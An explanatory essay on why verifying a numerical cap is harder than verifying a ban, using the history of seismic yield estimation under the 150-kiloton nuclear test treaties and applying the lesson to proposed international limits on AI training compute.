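# Why verifying a numerical cap demands more than verifying a ban: nuclear yield limits and AI training compute

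## Nuclear test limits and proposed limits on AI training

Between 1963 and 1996 governments negotiated four treaties that restrict nuclear test explosions. The treaties of 1963 and 1996 are bans, which forbid an activity at any size. The treaties of 1974 and 1976 are caps that permit explosions up to 150 kilotons and forbid larger ones. The difference matters most to the verifier, meaning the party, inspector or agency that checks whether others are keeping the rule. Suppose foreign instruments confirm that a country has set off a nuclear device underground. Under a complete ban, that confirmation is enough to prove a violation. Under a 150-kiloton cap, the verifier still has to work out how large the explosion was, because the country was allowed to test up to that limit.

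According to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, a seismic network has to detect an event and identify it as a nuclear explosion under any test treaty. Under a threshold treaty, it also has to estimate the explosion's size. Every estimate has some error, and for much of the 1980s American and Soviet officials argued about how much error was acceptable and which instruments should be used for the measurements.

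A similar dispute may arise over artificial intelligence (AI). Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would let companies and states train AI models only up to a stated amount of computation.

### The four test treaties

The first treaty, usually called the Limited (or Partial) Test Ban Treaty, covers the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in Moscow on August 5, 1963, and it entered into force on October 10. It forbids weapon tests "or any other nuclear explosion" in those places, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, so a party cannot evade the ban by calling its explosion peaceful. President Kennedy had wanted a complete ban but settled for this one when a complete ban proved impossible to negotiate, according to the Congressional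 Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008).

The 1963 treaty allows underground tests as long as they do not spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting them, according to *Partial Test Ban Treaty* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation. The treaty has unlimited duration and is still in force.

The nuclear powers responded by testing underground. In an underground test, a crew drills a shaft, lowers the device and its measurement cables to the bottom, seals the shaft and fires. The explosion vaporises and crushes the surrounding rock and sends out a shock wave. With distance, the shock wave weakens into seismic waves, vibrations like those from earthquakes, which travel through the Earth to instruments thousands of kilometres away. There is no flash to photograph, and if the seal holds, there is little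 or no debris to sample. Satellite images can show the drilling, but they give little information about the size of the bomb. Distant monitoring therefore relies mainly on seismic waves.

The treaties limit yield, the energy that a nuclear explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. One kiloton (kt) is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The treaties' limit of 150 kt is roughly ten times the yield of the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. A seismometer records only how much the ground moved, and analysts then have to convert that movement into kilotons.

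President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on July 3, 1974. The Federation of American Scientists hosts the full text on its page *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. Each side agreed not to conduct any underground weapon test "having a yield exceeding 150 kilotons", starting on March 31, 1976. Each side also promised to keep the number of its tests "to a minimum", but the treaty set no number that a verifier could check. For verification, the treaty text provided only for "national technical means", meaning that each country would monitor the other with its own satellites, seismometers and similar equipment, and neither would interfere with the other's monitoring.

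Article III of the 1974 treaty did not cover explosions for peaceful purposes. This left a gap, because engineers, especially in the Soviet Union, were then using nuclear explosions for jobs such as excavation and stimulating gas fields, and designers can learn something about weapons from such explosions. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which the two countries signed on May 28, 1976, applied the same 150 kt limit to each individual peaceful explosion and capped the combined yield of a salvo, a group of explosions fired together, at 1,500 kt. Verifiers of that treaty therefore have to estimate both the yield of each explosion and the combined yield of the salvo.

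Neither treaty entered into force for well over a decade. In 1976 each government announced that it would observe the 150 kt limit while it waited for ratification, according to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. The Reagan administration then rejected both treaties because it doubted that anyone could verify them, and in 1987 it began to negotiate new protocols, according to the Congressional Research Service. The first Bush administration completed the negotiations. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, lists the resulting verification provisions as seismic monitoring, on-site inspection and hydrodynamic yield measurement, which estimates yield from the shock wave in the rock close to the explosion. The Senate approved the treaties in 1990, and the 1974 treaty entered into force on December 11 of that year. After announcing the limit, the two countries had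 taken sixteen years to settle how to measure yields.

 That flatters the summit a little, since technical experts from both sides had held talks in Moscow in the weeks before it.

The 1974 treaty renews automatically every five years unless one side gives notice at least six months before a term ends. Counting from 1990, the current term runs to December 2030 if neither side has given notice. Neither party may terminate the 1976 treaty while the 1974 treaty remains in force.

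The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature on September 24, 1996. Under Article I, as printed in the NPT Briefing Book's compilation *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), each party undertakes not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear ...". The ban applies underground and everywhere else, whatever the purpose of the explosion. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) describes the CTBT as a "zero-yield treaty", so any nuclear explosion that monitors detect and trace to a party is a violation.

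After thirty years, the CTBT is still not in force. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not. According to the Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Support elsewhere is nearly universal. Gungor's *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (2026) reports that 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified by late August 2026.

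In the meantime, a mixture of law and habit restrains the holdouts. The five original nuclear powers have all declared moratoria on testing, but Chatham House's *Russia and the US put nuclear testing back on the table* (2025) points out that the global moratorium is not legally binding. Rusten argues in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* that the United States, Russia and China, having signed the treaty, may not act against its object and purpose. That argument does not apply to India, Pakistan or North Korea, which have not signed. North Korea is the last state known to have tested, in 2017. The moratorium also lacks the treaty's strongest means of verification, on-site inspections. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* notes that these become available only after the treaty enters into force.

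Under a test ban, countries argue about whether an explosion took place at all. Late in 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of having tested already, which both deny. In the 1980s nobody doubted that the Soviet Union was testing, and the dispute was about the yield of its tests. Yield would matter again if Washington or Moscow openly resumed testing, because with the CTBT not in force, the 1974 cap would be the main treaty limit on the size of their underground weapon tests.

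### Training compute: a total and a rate

The proposed limits on AI apply to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A modern AI model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, often billions or more. To train it, engineers feed in data, measure how far the model's output is from what they want, shift the values slightly and repeat the cycle an enormous number of times. The arithmetic is chiefly multiplication and addition of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part. Each such calculation is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25 FLOP, which is a one followed by 25 zeros.

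Confusingly, the industry uses nearly the same abbreviation for speed. FLOP/s, operations per second, is a rate, and it describes the capacity of a chip or a data centre, not what anyone has done with it. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that serves as a common yardstick, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at peak. The two quantities fit together simply:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × fraction of peak achieved × seconds of running time

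A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take a single H100 at peak speed 10^10 seconds, or a little over 300 years. A thousand chips would finish in about 116 days, ten thousand in under 12 days, and a hundred thousand in about 28 hours. Real runs reach only part of peak speed and take proportionally longer. Whether a run exceeds a limit on total compute therefore depends on how long it lasts as well as how many chips it uses.

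Nuclear yield is a total, like FLOP, and not a rate, like FLOP/s. A bomb releases its energy almost at once and produces one burst of seismic waves, so its duration is not an issue. A training run can last for months, and its operators can pause it, resume it and move it to another building.

Computing capacity is easier to see from outside than how it is used. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents (enough chips of any type to match 10,000 H100s) draws about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably find sites larger than that, at least when nobody is trying to hide them. But a satellite image doesn't show whether a site's chips spent the past month on one large training run, forty small ones, or answering customers' questions.

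### Caps and reporting thresholds

Several draft agreements would nonetheless cap the total. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, compared eight proposals for international control of AI. The four that set compute thresholds would all prohibit training above a fixed number of operations, somewhere between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and two of them would also cap the rate. Researchers and advocates wrote these texts, and governments have not negotiated any of them. Compute thresholds are appealing because compute is a proxy for something harder to measure, the point at which a model becomes capable of serious harm. But Koopmanschap and Barten observe that better algorithms get the same capability out of fewer operations, so the threshold has to come down over time to keep covering the same danger, whereas the 150 kt limit in the test treaties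 has not changed since 1974.

Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish "strict" thresholds, above which the activity is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which a developer needs a licence or has to accept monitoring. Only the strict thresholds are caps. Three of the four proposals set a regulated threshold below a strict one, so that the verifier is already watching a developer who approaches the strict threshold.

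Existing laws in the European Union and California use training compute thresholds to trigger obligations, not to limit training. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, work to reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission may change the threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) towards the total. Developers above the threshold must publish safety information about their models and report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish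 a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under either law, a company may train a model at 10^27 FLOP if it meets the resulting obligations.

An error in the count therefore has more serious consequences under a cap than under the European rule. Suppose a developer reports 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and the true figure is 1.1 × 10^25. Under the European rule, the company has missed a notification and some safety work, which a regulator can order it to do late. Under an international cap at 10^25, the run would violate the treaty, and a rival government could cite it as grounds for leaving the agreement. A domestic regulator can also start from the company's own count, since it can demand the records and punish a false count. A foreign verifier has neither power unless the treaty grants it, and the party doing the counting has the most to gain from a low number.

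## Detecting an event and estimating its size

Verifying a cap on the size of underground nuclear tests takes three steps. Monitors first detect that something shook the ground and locate it. They then identify the kind of event, for example whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. The last step, which a ban does not require, is to estimate the size of the explosion, with a stated error.

Some accounts divide the work into more steps, but yield still comes at the end. Richards's *Challenges and Achievements of Monitoring for Nuclear Test Explosions* breaks monitoring into six questions, starting with whether a station picked up a useful signal and ending with which country was responsible and then "how big was it?" The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) puts yield estimation in the last of four stages, which begins only once analysts suspect an explosion.

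### The three steps at 150 kilotons

Wind, ocean waves and traffic constantly shake the ground, and seismometers record this shaking as background noise. To detect an event, seismologists need a signal that stands out from that noise. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, on July 11, 1985, a group of seismometers in Norway recorded an explosion of only 0.25 kt at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, 3,800 kilometres away, with a signal about 30 times the noise level. A 150 kt explosion has 600 times that yield and a seismic magnitude of about 6.1, and instruments anywhere on Earth can detect it.

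Identification takes more work, mostly because there are so many earthquakes. Seismologists could rule out more than 90% of the seismic events in the Soviet Union from location and depth alone, since test shafts are not tens of kilometres deep. For the rest, they compared types of wave. An explosion pushes outward on the rock in all directions, which produces mainly compressional waves, in which the rock squeezes and stretches along the wave's path. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slide past each other, which produces mainly shear waves, in which the rock moves from side to side. Mine and quarry blasts are harder to tell from nuclear tests because they are explosions too. But industrial blasts of 1 to 10 kt happened less than once a year, so there was very little to confuse with a nuclear test at 150 kt.

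To estimate an explosion's size, analysts measure the height of a particular wave on the record, correct it for distance and for conditions at the recording station, and convert the result into kilotons using data from earlier explosions of known yield. A large yield helps much less with this estimate than with detection. According to the National Research Council, the waves from a 150 kt explosion are about 50 times larger than those from a 1 kt explosion. If wave size follows a power law between those two yields and beyond, a 300 kt explosion produces waves about 70% larger than a 150 kt explosion does, and a 164 kt explosion produces waves only about 7% larger. Differences in rock between test sites can easily change the waves by more than 7%.

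According to *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a 1988 conference paper from Columbia University's Lamont-Doherty Geological Observatory, the first two steps of verification were "easy" for the 150 kt treaties, but estimating yield had been "remarkably contentious". American and Soviet negotiators had opened new talks about yield estimation in November 1987. In 1997, the National Research Council agreed that locating and identifying such large explosions had caused little difficulty.

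### From a lawful event to a measured one

The claim that a cap demands more of a verifier than a ban does rests on four premises:

1. Under a ban, the occurrence of the event is the violation.
2. Under a cap, the event is lawful up to a stated quantity, so its occurrence is no evidence of a violation.
3. The verifier must therefore place the event on one side of a number.
4. To do that, the verifier needs a measurement with a known error and a calibrated scale.

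Soviet testing shows the difference between detecting an explosion and estimating its size. The Soviet Union set off more than 200 underground explosions between the signing of the 1974 treaty and 1988. Under a complete ban, the United States could have shown a violation by detecting and identifying any one of them. Under the cap, it could have known where and when every explosion took place and still had no evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the limit.

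The fourth premise requires both a known error and a calibrated scale. Without a known error, a reading of 160 kt can't show whether a test broke the 150 kt limit. If the instrument is accurate to within a factor of 1.05, the true yield almost certainly lies between 152 and 168 kt, so the test almost certainly broke the limit. If it is accurate only to within a factor of two, the true yield could be anywhere from 80 to 320 kt, and the test may have complied. Analysts also need a calibrated scale to convert ground motion into kilotons, which requires data from explosions of known yield, ideally at the same site.

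Hydrodynamic measurement can estimate the yield of an announced nuclear test, but it is no use for verifying a ban because it can't find a secret one. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, points out that the method needs sensors within metres of the explosion, advance notice of the test and foreign staff at the site.

Two of the four premises are too strong. Under a ban, any nuclear explosion is a violation, but a verifier who misses it or can't tell it from a mine blast has no case, which is a serious problem for very small explosions. Under a cap, the verifier doesn't have to place every event above or below the limit. A test measured at 20 kt needs no further study, because no plausible error would bring it up to 150 kt. Verifiers can sometimes judge a series of tests without settling the yield of each one, and the parties can agree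 in advance to overlook small excesses.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches of the 150 kt limit a year would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations about them. Weapon designers can't predict exactly how large an explosion will be, so a test planned at 150 kt might come out somewhat higher. According to FAS, the Soviet side raised the idea of an understanding about "mistakes", and the two governments discussed it in the autumn of 1974 and again in the spring of 1976. The United States added that it would review each breach to make sure that it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

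The understanding gave no figure for "slight". It spared both governments a crisis over a test at 155 kt, but a verifier still had to measure yields to tell a slight breach from a large one and to count the slight ones.

### How often a reading misleads

American officials in the 1980s put the uncertainty of their seismic estimates of Soviet yields at a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates lie between half and twice the true value. Errors of this kind multiply, so a reading of double the true yield is as likely as a reading of half. Statisticians handle this by assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, in the logarithm of the yield. The probability that a single test reads at or below the limit is then

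P = Φ( −1.96 × ln(W / L) / ln F )

W is the true yield, L is the limit and F is the factor of uncertainty. Φ is the share of a bell curve below a point a given number of standard deviations from its centre. The 1.96 comes from the 95% convention, since 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

Take a 300 kt test under the 150 kt limit, with a factor of two. The two logarithms are equal and cancel, which leaves Φ(−1.96), or 2.5%. One such test in 40 would read 150 kt or less. Now take a test at 164 kt, about 9% over the limit. The formula gives Φ(−0.25), or 40%, so it would pass about two times in five. With a better instrument, good to a factor of 1.3, it would still pass one time in four, a figure that Lamb also gives. The chance that a single test reads 150 kt or less works out as follows:

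| True yield | Factor of 2 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kt | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 164 kt | 40% | 33% | 25% |
| 190 kt | 25% | 13% | 4% |
| 225 kt | 13% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 300 kt | 2.5% | under 0.1% | practically zero |

The smallest of these figures indicate little more than "very rare". The Office of Technology Assessment warned that the bell curve is a fair approximation near its centre but a poor one at the extremes.

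The stated uncertainty of a seismic yield estimate also depends on the confidence level, which is 95% by convention. Lamb calculates that a factor of two at 95% confidence is equivalent to a factor of 1.27 at 50% confidence, so people can make seismic monitoring look hopeless or excellent by choosing which figure to quote.

In 1987, senators had trouble interpreting the uncertainty in yield estimates. Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who led the American side in the test-limit negotiations, told two committees that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kt "may have, with 95 percent probability, an actual yield as high as 300 kilotons". The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading, because a listener would conclude that the Soviet Union could almost certainly test at 300 kt without being caught. The 95 percent probability applies to the whole range from 75 to 300 kt, and 300 kt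 is the upper end of that range.

A 300 kt test has a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kt or less. The chance that a test measured at 150 kt was a 300 kt test is different because it also depends on how often the Soviet Union fired 300 kt tests. Instruments can't measure that frequency, so analysts have to judge it from what a government would gain by cheating and what it would risk.

The top row of the table shows a problem for the verifier, because a lawful 150 kt test is measured above the limit half the time. As Lamb notes, greater precision does not change this. It brings the estimates closer to 150 kt, but half of them are still above it. A country that obeys the treaty but tests right up to the limit will therefore regularly appear to be breaking it. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if the Soviet Union fired 20 tests at exactly 150 kt, there was a 92% chance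 that at least one would be measured at 225 kt or more, given a factor-of-two uncertainty.

A sensible verifier therefore would not accuse a country over a reading of 151 kt. Suppose it sets its threshold for accusation so that a lawful 150 kt test would exceed it only one time in 40. If the uncertainty is a factor of two, the threshold is 300 kt. A real 300 kt test would then escape accusation half the time, and a 164 kt test about 96% of the time. If the uncertainty is a factor of 1.3, the threshold falls to 195 kt, but a 164 kt test still escapes about 90% of the time. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also produces more false accusations. Only better measurement reduces both missed violations and false accusations, and it helps little when the yield is near the limit.

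The Office of Technology Assessment compared enforcing the 150 kt limit to enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A reading of 160 kt is like a radar reading of 58.7, which police ignore because speedometers and radar guns are both slightly inaccurate. Police do write tickets above 65, and by the same standard a verifier would need a reading of 180 to 190 kt to conclude that a violation was likely. That standard is reasonable if measurements are accurate to within a factor of 1.3, since a lawful 150 kt test would then read above 190 only about one time in 25. With a factor of two, it would do so one time in four, which is far too often to justify an accusation between nuclear powers.

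How much this uncertainty matters depends on the size of the cap. A factor of two covers readings from 0.5 to 2 kt at a 1 kt cap, and from 50 to 200 kt at a 100 kt cap. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the smaller range might offer less temptation to cheat than the larger one.

Under a complete ban, a verifier does not need to estimate the yield. The 164 kt explosion is a violation once monitors have detected it, identified it as nuclear and traced it to a party, even if one analyst estimates its yield at 100 kt and another at 250 kt.

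### Random error and bias

Some errors vary unpredictably from one measurement to the next, for example because background noise changes or two analysts read the same record slightly differently. These random errors partly cancel when an analyst combines many measurements. If n independent estimates each have a factor of uncertainty F, their average has a factor of F raised to the power 1/√n. In an example from the Office of Technology Assessment, three independent methods, each good to a factor of two, are together good to about a factor of 1.5.

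The same rule applies to repeated tests. To distinguish a country that fires every test at 164 kt from one that fires every test at 150 kt, a verifier has to average enough yield estimates to shrink the uncertainty factor to about 1.09, the ratio between the two yields. That takes about 60 tests if each estimate has an uncertainty factor of two, and nine if the factor is 1.3.

Test programmes mix large explosions with small ones, so analysts can't judge compliance by averaging the yields. They look at how the estimates cluster near the limit. By 1988, depending on the method, about 10 of the 200-odd Soviet explosions had central estimates above 150 kt. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. Without having to settle the yield of any single test, statistical studies, including one from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory,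 concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with a government observing the treaty.

Averaging many readings does not remove bias, which is an error that pushes every estimate in the same direction. Suppose the conversion from ground motion to kilotons gives answers that are 10% too low. A series of 164 kt tests would then average about 148 kt, just under the 150 kt limit, and more tests would only make the verifier more confident in the wrong answer. Bias in the other direction can make a compliant country appear to be breaking the limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that this had already happened because analysts had not properly allowed for geological differences between the American and Soviet test sites.

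The distinction also weakens the Office of Technology Assessment's argument that a country could not repeatedly test at twice the limit unnoticed. The Office calculated that if one 300 kt test in 40 is measured at 150 kt or less, the chance of this happening twice in a row is 1 in 1,600, and three times in a row is 1 in 64,000. But multiplying the odds assumes that each test's error is independent. Elsewhere in the same report, the Office explained that most of the uncertainty about Soviet tests near 150 kt came from doubt about the bias at the Soviet site, and that the quoted factor of two combined this doubt with the random error. If all the uncertainty came from bias, the chance of three low measurements in a row would be the same as the chance of one, 1 in 40. The true odds for three tests lay between 1 in 64,000 and 1 in 40.

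In response to the worry about repeated violations, the Office argued that a government can exploit bias only if the other side is underestimating its yields and the government has reason to think so. Random error doesn't help a cheat, because it can as easily raise an estimate as lower it. At a 1987 hearing, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan asked whether a 300 kt test might show up as 450 kt. Milo Nordyke, who directed verification work at Livermore, agreed that it could and said that an evader would have to take this into account. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, a 300 kt test would be estimated at 450 kt or more about one time in eight. Each further test above the limit adds another chance of an estimate too high to explain away.

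Bias is therefore the error that most needs attention. It can affect every method of estimating yield, because each relies on a signal that travels through some material to a sensor, and an analyst can misjudge how the material affects the signal. Lamb gave this reason for rejecting some witnesses' claim to Congress that hydrodynamic measurement was free of bias. Analysts can correct for bias by calibrating with an explosion of known yield at the site, comparing their estimate with the known yield and adjusting their other estimates by the same amount. The Office of Technology Assessment expected calibration to remove most of the bias and leave mainly random error. To calibrate the Soviet test site, though, the Americans needed a yield they could trust from a place the Soviet Union controlled, and in May 1988 they had not yet calibrated it.

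## Estimating yield from seismic waves

Seismologists convert ground motion recorded at a distant station into a magnitude, then convert the magnitude into a yield in kilotons. The second conversion caused most of the trouble in the 1980s because it depends on the rock in and under the test site. American analysts knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, but they had to judge tests in Kazakhstan.

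### From ground motion to magnitude

The first waves to arrive from a distant explosion are compressional waves that have travelled deep through the Earth, which seismologists call P waves. An analyst finds the largest swing in the first few seconds of the record and calculates the body-wave magnitude:

m = log10(A / T) + B

A is the size of the ground motion in nanometres (billionths of a metre), corrected for the instrument's magnification. T is the duration of one wave cycle, typically 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. B corrects for the weakening of the waves with distance. Because the scale is logarithmic, ground motion ten times larger adds 1 to the magnitude, and ground motion twice as large adds 0.3.

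One station gives a poor estimate because structures deep in the Earth focus the waves towards some stations and away from others, and the ground under a station can amplify them. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, magnitudes from single stations typically scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Most stations read consistently high or low, so analysts work out a correction for each one, which cuts the scatter to between 0.1 and 0.15. They then average over many stations at different distances and in different directions.

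Averaging the magnitudes from different stations can overstate the size of a small explosion. Suppose six stations' readings of an event would average magnitude 4.0, with three high and three low. If background noise hides the weak signals at the three low stations, the other three might average 4.5. American estimates of small Soviet events were 0.2 to 0.4 magnitude units too high for this reason until analysts began to allow for the stations that had recorded nothing. The problem doesn't arise at 150 kt, where every working station detects the signal, but it would matter for a much lower cap.

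### From magnitude to yield

Near any particular yield, the relation between magnitude and yield is close to a straight line if yield is on a logarithmic scale:

m = a + b × log10(Y)

Y is the yield in kilotons. The constant a is the magnitude of a 1 kt explosion on that line, and b is the amount by which the magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. To estimate a yield, the analyst turns the equation round:

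Y = 10^((m − a) / b)

If b is 0.75, doubling the yield adds only about 0.23 to the magnitude, so small errors in magnitude produce fairly large errors in the estimated yield. An error of 0.1 in the magnitude, or in a, changes the estimate by about 36%.

The United States kept its own values of a and b secret. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore printed the equation for P waves in 1988 without numbers for either the Nevada or the Soviet site. It did publish a full relation for another wave, called Lg, which travels through the Earth's crust by bouncing between the surface and the crust's lower boundary. For explosions in water-saturated rock, such as those in Nevada, the Lg magnitude is

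m(Lg) = 3.943 + 1.124 × log10(Y) − 0.0829 × (log10(Y))^2

The squared term makes the line curve, so its slope, which corresponds to b, falls from 1.12 at 1 kt to 0.96 at 10 kt and 0.76 at 150 kt. A value of b that works near 150 kt would therefore give wrong yield estimates at 5 kt.

Public evidence gives a rough value of a for P waves at Shagan River, the part of the Semipalatinsk test area in Kazakhstan where the Soviet Union carried out all its largest tests after 1976. Soviet engineers set off an explosion there on January 15, 1965, to dig a reservoir. *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions* (1989), published by the Norwegian seismic observatory NORSAR, describes this as the only explosion at the site whose yield anyone had discussed in the open literature by then.

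No one had published an exact yield, so the seismologists calculated it from the crater's radius. A 1970 paper by Myasnikov and colleagues gave a "scaled" radius of 51 metres, which is the real radius divided by the yield in kilotons to the power 1/3.4. The real radius was 204 metres, four times the scaled radius, so the yield was 4 to the power 3.4, or 111 kt.

The explosion had a measured magnitude of 5.87, but it broke through the surface, which changes the wave that normally reflects off the ground above a buried explosion and adds to the signal. The seismologists added 0.13 to correct for this, giving 6.00. With b at 0.75, a is about 4.47, so a 150 kt test at the site should have a magnitude of about 6.10. Without the correction, they would estimate a 150 kt test at roughly 224 kt.

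### Hot rock under Nevada

Hard or water-saturated rock around an explosion transmits energy well into seismic waves, while dry, porous rock absorbs a lot of it. The waves then travel through the mantle, the thick layer beneath the crust. Nevada is geologically young and active, and the mantle under the American test site there is hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy in P waves. The Soviet site in Kazakhstan sits on old, cold, stable rock that transmits them well.

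As a result, P waves from a Soviet test were about twice as large as P waves from an American test of the same yield, a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. In the equation, a is higher in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. An analyst who uses the Nevada value for a Soviet test treats the extra magnitude as extra yield. With b at 0.75 and an offset of 0.3, the estimate is too high by a factor of

10^(0.3 / 0.75) = 10^0.4 ≈ 2.5

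A lawful 150 kt test would appear to be about 377 kt, and a 60 kt test would appear to be at the limit.

Analysts at first assumed that the relation between seismic magnitude and yield was the same for all explosions in granite, wherever they took place. American analysts had based their formulas on tests in Nevada and on French tests in the Sahara in the 1960s. The French data could not expose the problem, because the mantle under the Algerian site seems to be hot, like the mantle under Nevada.

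The best evidence for the offset came from comparing P waves with surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth and largely bypass the hot mantle. If the Nevada mantle weakens P waves, American tests should have smaller P waves than Soviet tests with equally strong surface waves. Seismologists found this difference, and published such a comparison as early as 1972, two years before the two governments signed the 150 kt treaty. Measurements of heat flow, electrical conductivity and wave speed under the western United States also pointed to hot rock.

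One objection to the comparison was that an underground explosion can release stress built up in the surrounding rock, like a small earthquake, and so distort the surface waves. This had happened at some Shagan River tests. Seismologists could recognise the effect because it produces a side-to-side surface wave that a simple explosion does not, and they could largely remove it by calculating the force of the explosion separately. The Office of Technology Assessment judged the evidence for the offset strong but mostly indirect, because nobody had yet compared P waves from the Soviet site with an independently measured yield there.

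### The charge of likely violation

American agencies did correct for the offset, but for years they corrected too little. Scientific panels working for the government repeatedly recommended a larger correction during the decade before 1988, and the government raised the figure several times. The correction made an enormous difference to whether the Soviet Union seemed to be complying. With b at 0.75, a Soviet test of magnitude 6.10 would read as follows:

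| Correction for the offset | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 440 kt |
| 0.1 | 320 kt |
| 0.2 | 240 kt |
| 0.3 | 175 kt |
| 0.35 | 150 kt |
| 0.4 | 130 kt |

All six rows describe the same seismic record, which was ample proof that a nuclear explosion had taken place. Its reliability as evidence that the explosion was larger than 150 kt depended on the correction, which specialists still disputed in the 1980s.

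On March 10, 1987, the Reagan administration reported to Congress that Soviet nuclear tests "constitute a likely violation of legal obligations" under the 1974 treaty. The administration may have drawn on secret intelligence as well as seismic data. But a Defense Intelligence Agency review panel had concluded that seismic evidence was the most reliable way to estimate Soviet yields, as the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory told a senator in a letter that February. So if the seismic evidence was weak, the administration probably had no stronger evidence for the charge.

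The Soviet Union came under suspicion because of the size of its seismic signals and a change in its testing. Several Shagan River tests had clearly larger magnitudes than American tests of 150 kt, but the offset would produce this difference even if both countries were obeying the limit. Evernden and Marsh used this argument against the charge in August 1987. Jack Evernden, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, had submitted an unclassified report on the offset to the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1977, ten years before the charge.

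The Office of Technology Assessment examined the yield estimates in 1988, using calculations by the Columbia University seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues. With a correction of 0.35, P waves alone gave estimates of 140 to 176 kt for the six largest Shagan River tests from 1976 to 1986, with an average of about 153 kt. Including surface waves lowered the highest estimate, for a test on December 27, 1981, from 176 to 161 kt, and the average to about 150 kt. All six were within the scatter that the Office expected from a country testing up to the limit.

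These calculations aren't fully independent, because Sykes and his colleagues had chosen 0.35 to bring the P-wave yields into line with the surface-wave yields. Agreement between the two therefore doesn't confirm the correction. The calculations show that the Soviet tests looked lawful if surface waves had the same relation to yield in Kazakhstan as elsewhere. There were good physical reasons to expect that, but it was still an assumption.

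The change in Soviet testing was harder to interpret. About two years after the treaty was signed, the largest explosions at the Kazakhstan site became markedly bigger. Some analysts inferred that the Soviet Union had first tested up to the limit and then exceeded it, but nothing showed that the earlier tests had been at the limit. A similar pattern had appeared at the same site in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests there from its Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya. There was also speculation in 1982 that the apparent increase coincided with a change in the official American method of estimating yields.

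The Soviet offer to let American scientists calibrate the site was also evidence against the charge. Seismologists still had the old records, so calibration would improve the estimates for past tests as well as future ones, and would have helped the United States prove any past cheating. The Office rightly treated this as a non-technical point, since governments sometimes make offers that they expect the other side to refuse. This offer, however, led to measurements.

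### From a factor of two to a factor of 1.3

In 1974, negotiators accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty at 90% confidence as good enough for verification. Officials in the 1980s also used a factor of two, but at 95% confidence. At that level, the 1974 uncertainty would be a factor of about 2.3, assuming a bell curve, or about 2.5 according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Official estimates had therefore improved somewhat by the time the Reagan administration judged them inadequate.

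The Office argued that seismologists could do better than a factor of two, which reflected the agencies' practice at the time, because the agencies had not yet incorporated newer methods that use surface waves and Lg waves. For tests in Nevada, where the true yields were available for comparison, P waves alone gave an uncertainty factor of 1.45. Lg waves gave 1.74, and seismic moment, a measure of the force of the explosion taken from surface waves, gave 2.13. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency combined all three and got 1.33.

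The rule for averaging equally precise estimates extends to methods that differ in precision. If their uncertainty factors are F1, F2 and F3 and the analyst gives more weight to the more precise ones, the combined factor F satisfies

1 / (ln F)^2 = 1 / (ln F1)^2 + 1 / (ln F2)^2 + 1 / (ln F3)^2

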